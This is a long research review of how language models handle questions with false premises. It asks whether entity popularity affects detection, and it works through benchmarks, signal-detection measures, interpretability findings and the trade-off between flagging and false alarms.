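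Accuracy on this test also isn't a flagging rate. If *F* is the share of false-premise questions for which a model answers "yes", and *A* is the share of sound questions for which it wrongly answers "yes", then on minimal pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{F + (1 - A)}{2}$$

GPT-4's single-hop score of 0.60 therefore means that *F* was 20 percentage points higher than *A*. GPT-4 could have objected to 60% of the false premises and 40% of the sound ones, or to 90% and 70%. The study doesn't report which. If unfamiliar names raised both *F* and *A*, accuracy might not change.

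Some of the other models seem to have given much the same answer regardless of the question. Llama 2 labelled almost every question as having a false assumption, and so scored 0.50 on both synthetic sets and 0.49 on the real queries. Google's PaLM 2 and Flan-T5 tended to answer "no". These scores can't show whether popularity matters, because a model that answers every question the same way does so for famous and obscure entities alike.

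### Other explanations for the gap

Syn-(QA)² uses "long-tail" for rare questions, even if the entities in them are famous. Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan are two of India's best-known film stars, but few people have asked how they are related. *RPDR* (2026) calls a question long-tail if its subject's frequency falls below a threshold. *TailNLG* (2026) classifies entities mainly by Wikidata counts, which put the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the long tail but not London or Google. The question about Kapoor and Khan probably wouldn't count as long-tail by either standard.

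Syn-(QA)²'s selection method may even exclude the most obscure entities. It requires two people to match on three properties, so Wikidata must list at least three of the relevant properties for each of them. Someone with only sex and occupation recorded can't be replaced or serve as a replacement. The number of people excluded for this reason is unknown, but those who remain are probably better documented than the average Wikidata entry.

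The replacement step also changes how famous the people in a question are. Ranbir Kapoor is a bigger star than the actor Imran Khan, so the false version names the more famous person in this pair, though the true version may do so in others. The true version here is also ambiguous, because the most famous Imran Khan is the former prime minister of Pakistan, who isn't Aamir Khan's nephew. A model that confused the two would reject a true premise and lose a point because they share a name, not because the name is obscure.

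Wording is another possible cause, since real search queries vary in style while the single-hop questions all follow templates. Wording alone can have a very large effect. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims, using queries that presupposed the claims with five levels of strength. With reasoning turned off, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B was accurate 72.7% of the time at the weakest level and 15.5% at the strongest. Qwen 3 8B, with reasoning turned on, fell from 80.0% to 55.2%. Both drops are much larger than the gap of 7 to 14 points between the two differently worded sets of questions.

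Adding four examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's single-hop score from 0.50 to 0.60. The false premises in those examples were that Julius Caesar conquered Australia and that the invisible cloak in *Harry Potter* has a colour. These are absurd claims about famous subjects. A model might learn from them to look for absurdity, which might not help it catch a plausible false premise, such as two Indian film stars being related.

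The premises differ between the two sets. Kim and colleagues' questionable assumptions include unverifiable ones as well as false ones. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?", whose assumption could become true later. It makes a similar criticism of the multi-hop questions in Syn-(QA)², where swapping a name can leave it unclear whether the premise is false or only impossible to verify. It also says the swaps can make questions sound unnatural.

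This problem is likely to be worse for obscure people. Daswani and colleagues acknowledge that checkers often have to infer from missing records that something didn't happen. That inference is much less safe for two little-known doctors than for Kapoor and Khan. Some premises labeled false could therefore be true, and a model that accepted them would be marked wrong. Even a perfect model would then appear to do worse on obscure entities.

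Real queries have the advantage that people have asked them before. If many people search for something that never happened, someone may have written a page explaining that it didn't, and a model could learn the correction from it. This effect would come from the popularity of the question, and it could occur with both famous and obscure subjects.

### Free-form answers tell a different story

Daswani and colleagues also tested the models by simply asking them the questions, as people usually do, without asking whether the questions contained false assumptions. They used 50 false-premise and 50 true-premise questions from each synthetic set, and two of the researchers judged whether each answer was acceptable. GPT-4's answers to the single-hop questions were acceptable 89% of the time, though it had scored only 0.60 when asked to detect the false assumptions. Llama 2's were acceptable 79%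 of the time, though it had answered "yes" to nearly everything in the detection test.

The study doesn't report results for false-premise questions separately, but we can calculate a minimum from its totals. GPT-4 gave 11 unacceptable answers to the 100 single-hop questions. Even if all 11 were on the 50 false-premise questions, it handled 39 of those acceptably, or 78%. For Llama 2 the minimum is 29 of 50, or 58%.

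Daswani and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no test is hard because it puts a question inside another question. Flan-T5 always answered "no" to prompts of the form "Is {Q} a question?", even though Q was always a question. If they are right, low scores on the test partly reflect trouble with the format, so the scores are a poor guide to how often GPT-4 would catch a false premise in conversation. The format alone wouldn't explain why GPT-4 did better on real queries, since it was the same for both sets of queries.

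On the multi-hop questions, GPT-4's answers were acceptable only 66% of the time, about the same as its detection score. These questions require more steps of reasoning, so this isn't evidence about popularity either. The researchers didn't judge free-form answers to the real search queries, so it is unknown whether the gap between real and synthetic questions would appear in ordinary use.

### Do later benchmarks report results by popularity?

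Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a much larger dataset, *KG-FPQ*, with about 178,000 questions from 14,860 true facts about art, people and places. They changed one part of each fact in six ways. For example, John Lennon died in New York City, and one changed version has him dying in Liverpool. They turned that version into a yes-or-no question ("Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?") and a question that takes the false claim as its premise ("Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?").

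They compared models, question formats, subject areas and how confusing the change was, but not how popular the entities were. Their results still show why a study of popularity must keep the type of false premise fixed. On the yes-or-no questions about art, models averaged 69.8% when the false answer was closely connected to the subject and of the same kind as the true one, as Liverpool is. They averaged 87.9% when it was unconnected and of a different kind, such as the *Mona Lisa* as a place of death. The difference was smaller on the false-premise questions, 48.0% against 54.9%.

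Popularity could easily get mixed up with this effect. A famous person has links to many more places, people and works than someone like George Rankin, so there are more plausible wrong answers. A program that creates false premises from these links might therefore produce harder ones for famous people, which would hide any advantage models get from knowing more about them.

KG-FPQ also asked false-premise questions only when a model had already confirmed the true fact. This would filter out many obscure facts. Zhu and colleagues did not sort their results by popularity, and doing so would have shown only whether popularity matters among facts a model seems to know. The closest they came was comparing three subject areas. Models confirmed true facts most reliably about people but resisted false premises best about places. This is thin evidence against a link between knowledge and resistance,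 because there were only three areas and some models tended to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question.

*MultiHoax* has 700 multi-hop false-premise questions, 100 for each of seven countries. The six models did worst on questions about the United States, even though English-language text covers it more thoroughly than Iran or Italy. On average, they answered 17% of the American questions correctly, compared with 23% to 25% for each of the other countries. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 37% on American questions and 45% to 52% on the rest. The questions are grouped by country, not popularity, so this is only indirect evidence about obscure entities.

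Shafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because they used another Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to draft the questions. If Haiku knew more about the United States, it could write subtler falsehoods about the country. The scoring may also explain the result. Each question had three plausible wrong answers and "I do not know", and the country scores count every "I do not know" as correct, whether the model had noticed the false premise or was just unsure. A model that is more confident about American subjects would pick a wrong answer more often. The result may therefore show that familiarity makes models readier to answer, not that it makes them worse at spotting errors.

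Newer benchmarks divide their results by factors other than entity popularity. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested false claims about well-known politicians. It varied the type of wording that carried the presupposition and whether the sentence was a question, a negation or a statement about what might be the case. A GPT model rejected 84% of the false presuppositions, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. Since all the politicians were well known, their fame can't account for a difference that large.

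*RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations, using 400 minimal pairs. Unlike Syn-(QA)², it reports the two error rates separately. The models detected 49.45% of the false premises and wrongly challenged only 0.55% of the sound requests, so a general habit of objecting can't explain the detections. But *RPCBench* groups its pairs by type of error and source dataset, not by popularity. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reused the single-hop pairs from Syn-(QA)² on newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash, but it compared methods for catching false premises, not results for famous and obscure entities.

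### Studies that do vary popularity

Researchers have carefully varied entity popularity in other tasks. *CommonWhy* (2026) tests whether models can work out causes using common sense and facts about particular entities. It draws one set of questions about popular entities and another about obscure ones from the same underlying rules, so the two sets require the same reasoning. Every model did worse on the obscure entities. The questions contain no false premises, so the study doesn't measure whether models flag them, but the same design would work for that.

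*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise sorts answers to ordinary questions by page views, and *Beyond Questions* sorts lists of facts by Wikidata statements. Neither paper asks models to reject false premises.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, come closer to testing this. They invented over 60,000 names, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference, by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appear in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. Then they asked questions like "When was 'X' first introduced?", which falsely presuppose that the thing exists. They measured how often models abstained, meaning they declined to give the information for any reason.

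Jung and Gonen also asked about real entities, both common (at least 500 mentions in the collection) and rare (at most 15). Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the abstention rate for invented names correlated more strongly with the rate for rare entities (0.755) than with the rate for common ones (0.322). They conclude that researchers can use invented names in place of rare ones to study how models behave.

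The study shows how abstention relates to frequency when the premise is true, but not whether models catch more false premises about common things than about rare ones. The rare and common things all exist, so the questions about them have true premises, at least about existence. The only false premises concern invented names with no mentions at all. Part of the correlation may also come from some models being more cautious overall, since the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common things.

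Abstention can also mean denying that something exists, expressing uncertainty, asking for more context or answering about a similar name in case the user had made a typo. When asked about common things, models often assumed that the thing existed and declined only to give the detail, for instance because the thing had no particular date. Most of these replies wouldn't count as flagging a false premise.

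*ballast evalsets*, a public collection of test questions, already contains data for a direct test. It includes PopQA items, each with a popularity score, a popularity decile and a list of wrong answers. George Rankin, for example, is in decile 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the wrong answers for his occupation include "guitarist" and "composer". It would be easy to turn such wrong answers into questions with false premises, such as "What kind of guitar did George Rankin play?", for people in every decile. But a fact with only one right answer, such as a birthplace, would suit the test better than an occupation.

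## Does rejecting a premise about an obscure entity show that the model knows it is false?

Rejecting a premise about an obscure entity does not by itself show that the model knows the premise is false. A model that rejects the premise of "What kind of guitar did George Rankin play?" may have learned enough about Rankin to rule out that he played guitar, or it may reject anything about him that it can't confirm, including the true premise that he became a major general.

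A little algebra shows how much this can mislead a study that asks only false-premise questions. Suppose a model can settle a fraction *k* of the premises about some group of people, always correctly. It can't settle the rest, so it rejects a fraction *r* of them whether they are true or false. The flagging rate *F* and the false-alarm rate *A* are then:

$$F = k + (1-k)\,r \qquad A = (1-k)\,r \qquad F - A = k$$

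The table compares two imaginary models with identical knowledge. Both know enough to judge 90% of premises about famous people and 10% of premises about obscure ones. The sceptical model rejects 95% of the premises it can't judge, and the credulous model rejects 5%.

| Model | Measure | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Flagging rate | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Sceptical | False-alarm rate | 9.5% | 85.5% |
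| Credulous | Flagging rate | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Credulous | False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 4.5% |

A study that reported only flagging rates would find almost no effect of popularity in the sceptical model and a very large one in the credulous model. Subtracting the false-alarm rate gives 90 points for famous people and 10 for obscure ones in both models, which reflects the real difference in their knowledge. The formula is a simplification because actual models often have partial evidence about a premise.

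### How well do models tell true premises from false ones?

Wang and colleagues measured both rates in August 2026, using the single-fact pairs from Syn-(QA)², in which swapping one name makes a premise false. They turned each premise into a plain statement and asked models whether it was true or false. For example, a question asking in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe becomes the statement that she gave birth to him. They used 300 false and 300 true statements, and models had to reply with a single word, so they couldn't say they were unsure.

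The results below are for models working from memory. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on false and true premises, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | False premises rejected | True premises rejected | Balanced accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98.0% | 91.0% | 53.5% | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96.3% | 85.0% | 55.7% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 77.3% | 59.3% | 1.00 |
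| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 74.0% | 59.2% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 26.0% | 83.2% | 2.07 |

The last column, *d′* ("d-prime"), isn't in the study but follows from its counts. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that every premise gives the model some level of suspicion, and that the model rejects the premise if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies in a bell curve around one average for true premises and around a higher average for false ones. *d′* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

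$$d' = z(F) - z(A)$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Llama 3 rejected 96.0% of false premises and 77.3% of true ones. Since *z*(0.960) is 1.75 and *z*(0.773) is 0.75, its *d′* is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.00, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. For Gemma 4, *d′* is 2.05 − 1.34 = 0.71, or an AUROC of about 0.69. Gemini rejected fewer than half of the true premises, so its second term is negative and its *d′* is 1.43 − (−0.64) = 2.07, or an AUROC of about 0.93.

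A benchmark with only false premises would rank Gemma 4 first and Gemini and Qwen 2.5 tied for last, with 277 of 300 rejected each. But Gemma 4 rejected nearly every premise and was the worst at telling true premises from false ones, while Gemini was by far the best. The order of the four smaller models is less certain. With 300 premises of each kind, the standard error of *d′* is roughly 0.13 to 0.20, so the gap between Gemma 4 and Llama 3 could be due to chance.

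Under the simple formula above, Llama 3 could settle only about 19% of the premises and rejected 95% of the rest. Gemini could settle about 66% and rejected 77% of the rest. The true-or-false format may have inflated these rejection rates, because a model that might have said "I'm not sure" in conversation had to choose. The figures are also averages over whatever mix of famous and obscure people the dataset contains.

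### Do search results fix the problem?

If models reject true premises only because they lack information, giving them that information should make them reject fewer. Wang and colleagues collected the Wikipedia page of each entity in a premise and gave the models either the four most relevant passages or all of them.

The smaller models did better when given four passages. Llama 3 accepted 44.3% of true premises, up from 22.7%, and Gemma 4 accepted 43.0%, up from 9.0%. Both still rejected 95% of false premises, so their *d′* rose to about 1.5, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. With all the passages, Llama 3 accepted only 12.7% of true premises, and Gemma 4 rejected only 67.3% of false ones. The researchers noticed that smaller models produced more gibberish with that much text.

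Gemini was more likely to reject a premise when it had passages. It accepted 74.0% of true premises from memory, 67.7% with four passages, and 53.0% when it also reasoned before answering. With web search, it accepted 76.3% of true premises and rejected 93.7% of false ones, giving a *d′* of 2.24, only slightly better than from memory alone.

The researchers conclude that models reject presuppositions they can't prove. This would explain why giving a model passages can do harm. A Wikipedia page leaves out most true facts about a person, so a model that treats missing facts as false will reject many true premises. Pages on obscure people are usually shorter and leave out more, so the harm should be greater for them. The researchers didn't test this, but it would matter for any product that uses search to check questions about little-known people.

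Gemini's advantage was also smaller on statements taken from questions about cancer. It rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 32.8% of the true ones, so its *d′* was about 1.0, half its score on the Wikidata facts.

### What does extra flagging cost?

Wang and colleagues also looked at full answers to the questions, which are closer to what a user would see. They compared models that simply answered with models that listed the question's presuppositions, checked each one, and then wrote an answer based on the results. Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer from 1 to 5. In the table, a flag is an answer to a false-premise question that scored 4 or 5, meaning it clearly said the premise was false. A false alarm is an answer to a true-premise question that scored 1, meaning it wrongly said the question contained a false claim or refused to answer for that reason. The models had no outside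 evidence.

| Model | Method | Flagging rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Simply answering | 76% | 8% | 2.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Checking premises | 93% | 26% | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | Simply answering | 60% | 31% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | Checking premises | 85% | 91% | −0.30 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Simply answering | 44% | 21% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Checking premises | 81% | 56% | 0.73 |

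The three steps raised Gemini's flagging rate by 17 points but left its *d′* unchanged, so it objected more often without getting better at telling true premises from false ones. Llama 3 ended up challenging sound questions slightly more often than unsound ones, partly because another 10% of its replies to false-premise questions hinted at the problem without correcting it properly. Simply telling a model to look for false assumptions has a similar side effect.

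The extra flags are worth the false alarms only if false premises are common enough. The researchers labelled a sample of 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% had a false premise, compared with the quarter that Yu and colleagues found on Reddit. The WildChat sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be between 8% and 21%, and the annotators disagreed about 15 of the 100 questions. The researchers add that the rate may be higher in medicine and law, where ordinary users know less.

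If 13% of questions had false premises, 1,000 questions would include 130 of them. If Gemini's rates carried over from the synthetic questions, it would correctly flag about 99 of these when simply answering and wrongly challenge about 70 true premises. Checking premises first would raise those numbers to about 121 and 226, which is 22 more correct flags and 156 more wrong challenges. Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation from the grades, weighting false-premise questions at 13% and true-premise questions at 87%, and found that simply answering came out best.

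### What happens with names that don't exist?

Researchers can test the extreme case of obscurity by inventing names that appear nowhere in the training text. Any question that presumes the named thing exists has a false premise, so a model could get a perfect score by doubting every unfamiliar name. In practice, models range from doubting nearly all invented names to accepting most of them.

In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen invented terms as well as names. For example, they spliced "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They counted any reply that gave information about the invented thing as a hallucination. Across all the questions, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Some of Llama's success probably comes from its general caution.

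The wording of the question made a large difference. Six models gave information 16.2% of the time on average when asked whether a thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The gap was much wider for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, set to a low level of reasoning. It failed to deny or express doubt about invented entities only 4.7% of the time when asked whether they existed, but it supplied details 80.4% of the time when asked where they were or took place. The wording shouldn't matter so much if the model had settled that a name was fake. It seems to have had a weak suspicion, which it expressed when asked directly but not when the question assumed the entity was real.

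Larger models weren't consistently better. On the same kind of "where" question, Qwen 3 14B gave details 16.1% of the time, while Qwen 3 32B did so 43.1% of the time. Jung and Gonen also read 64 replies in which models had abstained and found false information about related things in 11 of them. The benchmark would count those replies as successes, though they would still mislead a user.

Apple's on-device model has the opposite problem to Gemma 4's. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the version that app developers can use, which has about 3 billion parameters. The test had 110 false-premise questions, such as requests for a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable ones. The model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions, compared with 26.4%, 12.7% and 7.3% for three other small models. Apple's model declined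 or challenged the premise in the remaining 30.9%, but wrongly declined only one of the 150 answerable questions (0.7%).

Those rates give a *d′* of about 2.0, twice Llama 3's score on the statements from Syn-(QA)², even though Llama 3 rejected 96% of false premises and Apple's model caught at most 30.9%. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, and three false alarms instead of one would have lowered the *d′* for Apple's model to about 1.6. The 30.9% also includes replies that only declined to answer, so the flagging rate is probably lower. Still, the result shows that a model that rarely flags false premises may be able to distinguish them from true ones but be biased toward accepting premises.

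Pandey and colleagues made Apple's model more cautious by asking it each question five times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut confident fabrication from 75.0% to 2.6%. On ordinary factual questions, it raised the accuracy of the answers the model gave from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the model answered only 28.2% of the time.

Programming offers a cleaner test, because public registries list which software packages exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 models 270 impossible requests and 91 similar but possible ones. Some of the impossible requests involved a package that had never existed. When asked to use the invented package "dotenv-vault-lite", DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the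 package as real. An attacker could register such an invented name and fill the package with malicious code.

These models showed little scepticism, wrongly refusing only one of 1,547 possible requests. They caught 86% of misspelled package names but made up code for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional ones. A misspelled name resembles a real package, so the model can use what it has learned about the real one. To reject an invented name that looks ordinary, the model would have to recognise that it had no record of the package.

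Size helped much more with requests that broke a known rule than with requests involving plausible packages and features that didn't exist. For impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements, models with up to 7 billion parameters hallucinated 84% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 32% of the time. For the nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. This fits the difference between the two ways to reject a premise, since a model can reject an impossible algorithm using a theorem but has no fact that rules out the existence of another small software package.

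Models also differ in how they handle real people they barely recognise. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how widely models recognise a name. Replies of "unknown" were common for little-recognised groups of names and close to zero for universally known ones. But some models often replied "unknown", while others always produced a confident biography. This means *r* in the formula above is high for some models and close to zero for others, so averaging flagging rates over many models could hide opposite effects of popularity.

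### Can models tell which names they know?

A model could avoid both extremes by doubting claims about unfamiliar names and trusting claims about familiar ones. There is good evidence that models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but recognising a name isn't the same as knowing whether a claim about it is true.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match ideas that people can recognise. They tested features on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how often it was active on each group:

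$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here *f* is the share of entities in a group that activate the feature. The best features were active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown ones, and the same features worked for all four entity types. A feature for known entities was active on the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown entities was active on the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

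Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, though it had previously declined to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for known entities and known answers suppress them. The known-entity features were active when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the "can't answer" features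 stayed active and Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Artificially activating the known-entity features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess.

The "can't answer" features are active both when Haiku questions a user's premise and when it lacks the information to answer. If Haiku objected to a question about George Rankin's guitar, they might be active only because it didn't recognise Rankin. Its reply could then read as a correction even though Haiku had no information about whether he played guitar.

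This account of Haiku is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose examples where it worked.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

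The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, and it said it couldn't do so with confidence. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

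Several known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, Haiku refused to answer. Recognizing Karpathy seems to have turned off Haiku's default refusal, even though it had no reliable memory of his papers. If so, Karpathy's greater fame made Haiku do worse on him than on the less famous researcher.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested recognition and factual knowledge on the same names. The study asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the model began its answer, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its activity was in a few neurons. If *aᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i*, then one of the two measures is:

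$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2} \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The IPR would be 0.5 if two neurons shared all the activity equally, and 0.01 if a hundred did. The other measure, entropy, is high when activity is spread out.

For athletes, the better of the two measures separated famous names from obscure real ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Between obscure real athletes and invented ones, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.82. Brzezinka picked the model's best layer each time, and in the study's main comparison that selection alone could produce an AUROC of about 0.70 by chance, so the smallest model may not have separated these groups at all. Any separation in the larger models may come from the spelling of the invented names. The signal mostly shows that a name is unfamiliar, so it doesn't help determine whether an unfamiliar person exists or whether a claim about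 them is true.

Recognising a famous athlete also didn't mean that a model could describe them correctly. Brzezinka counted how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five of its answers. Under strict grading, the counts from the smallest model to the largest were 0, 2, 10 and 19. Small models often identified the athlete and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The low counts were partly due to answers that hit a length limit, but even under more lenient grading they were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The activity measures also did not consistently predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong.

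The models hardly ever acted on the signal. Of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. The questions asked who a person was and didn't include false claims about real people, so the study measured recognition and accuracy rather than whether the models flag false premises.

If other models work as Haiku seems to, a false premise that combines two famous names could be especially hard to catch. Any current model recognises both names in "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?", and both could suppress the default doubt. The model would then have to rely on knowing who founded Google to reject the question.

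## When do models miss false premises about famous entities?

Models seem most likely to miss a false premise about a famous entity when the premise fits what people usually say about it. "In what year did Albert Einstein win an Olympic medal?" sounds odd because hardly anyone writes about Einstein and sport. "In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" sounds plausible, but he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. Texts very often mention Einstein, the Nobel Prize and relativity together, and many of those texts probably don't mention what the prize was for.

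Fame therefore gives a model more text from which to learn the truth, but it also creates strong associations that can make a falsehood seem plausible. The question about Zuckerberg founding Google has the same problem, since he did found a technology giant. A model has few associations with George Rankin, so a false premise about him rarely seems either plausible or implausible.

### Errors that come from strong associations

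*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025) has the best data on how such errors vary with popularity. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. None contained a false premise, so the study measured the kinds of mistakes the models made, not whether they flagged false premises.

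The researchers split the wrong answers into two groups by how much they depended on the person's name. In one example, a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but he is closely associated with Chicago, so his name leads the model to the wrong city. The paper itself makes a similar mistake when it gives "Chicago" as the correct answer to where Obama studied. He taught law there but was never a student in the city. In the other group, the name has little effect on the answer, as when a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston says that she was born in Portland.

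To tell the two apart, the researchers ran each sentence again while preventing the model from using the name when it chose its answer. They then compared the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

*P*(*a*) is the normal probability of answer *a*, *Q*(*a*) is its probability with the name blocked, and *M*(*a*) is the average of the two. The divergence is zero if blocking the name doesn't change any probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 10%. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" only cuts the probability of "Portland" from 30% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.002 nats. The researchers called a wrong answer association-driven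 if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it wasn't.

They also sorted people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results for the lowest and highest groups.

| Llama 3 8B's answer | Least viewed people | Most viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, association-driven | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, unassociated | 94% | 34% |

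The model got 48% of answers about famous people wrong, compared with 95% for little-known people. But associations caused 29% of its mistakes about the most viewed people and only about 1% of those about the least viewed.

This limits how useful popularity is as a warning sign. Low page views help identify answers that a model may have made up from nothing, separating these unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral. For association-driven errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 and 0.52, which is about chance.

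The table shows why. If a filter removed every unassociated error, 660 of 1,000 answers about the most viewed people would remain, and 140 of those (21%) would be wrong. Of 1,000 answers about the least viewed people, about 60 would remain, and about 10 of those (17%) would be wrong. Once a model has strong associations with a person, the person's fame does little to predict whether its answer is right.

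This result partly follows from the method. The researchers picked out the wrong answers that depended heavily on the name, and models depend more on names they have seen often, so these errors were bound to involve well-known people. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary because it is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it too.

Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity helped only a little in telling wrong answers from correct ones. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Llama's unassociated errors but only 0.69 on its association-driven errors.

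Training Llama to refuse worked much better on unassociated errors than on association-driven ones. After it was trained to refuse questions where it would otherwise make an unassociated error, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that led to association-driven errors, no more often than questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). When it was trained on association-driven errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

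A model should be even less likely to catch a false premise when it matches the wrong answer the model's own associations would have produced. "In which Chicago hospital was Barack Obama born?" is an example, though any current model would probably catch the error because people have written so much about where Obama was born. The study tested no such questions and used two small models from 2024, so this claim is an inference.

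Other research also suggests that wrong answers often come from better-known facts. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, and 20% to 40% named something that appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. The first figure is weak evidence on its own, because even a random guess will often be more popular than an obscure right answer. The second is stronger because a random guess would rarely appear with the subject more often than the right answer does.

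*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) gives a formula for this effect. The researchers used pairs of prompts that share most of their wording but have different right answers, one better known than the other. They found that the error rate *R* depends on *P*, how many times more common the better-known fact is:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here α sets how steeply errors increase, and *P*꜀ is the value of *P* at which the formula gives no errors. Because of the logarithm, going from twice as common to four times as common adds as many errors as going from four times to eight. By this account, a false premise about Einstein's prize should be more likely to mislead a model the more often people write about relativity compared with the photoelectric effect.

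These mistakes can also be hard to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped questions by how often the names in the question and answer appear together. When the names appeared together more often, models rated their answers as more certain and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten attempts, even when it was wrong. In the group whose names appeared together most often, most methods for detecting errors did barely better than chance.

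### The Moses illusion

People make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", even if they know that Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, or more generally a semantic illusion. By the definitions used here, answering "two" accommodates a false premise.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews research on the Moses illusion, which is people's failure to notice a wrong name in a question. The research began with a 1981 study by Erickson and Mattson, who warned people that some questions might be distorted. People still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. When the wrong name came first and people only had to judge a statement true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%. People noticed the error less often when the wrong name was closer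 in meaning to the right one, and replacing Moses with Nixon made the illusion disappear.

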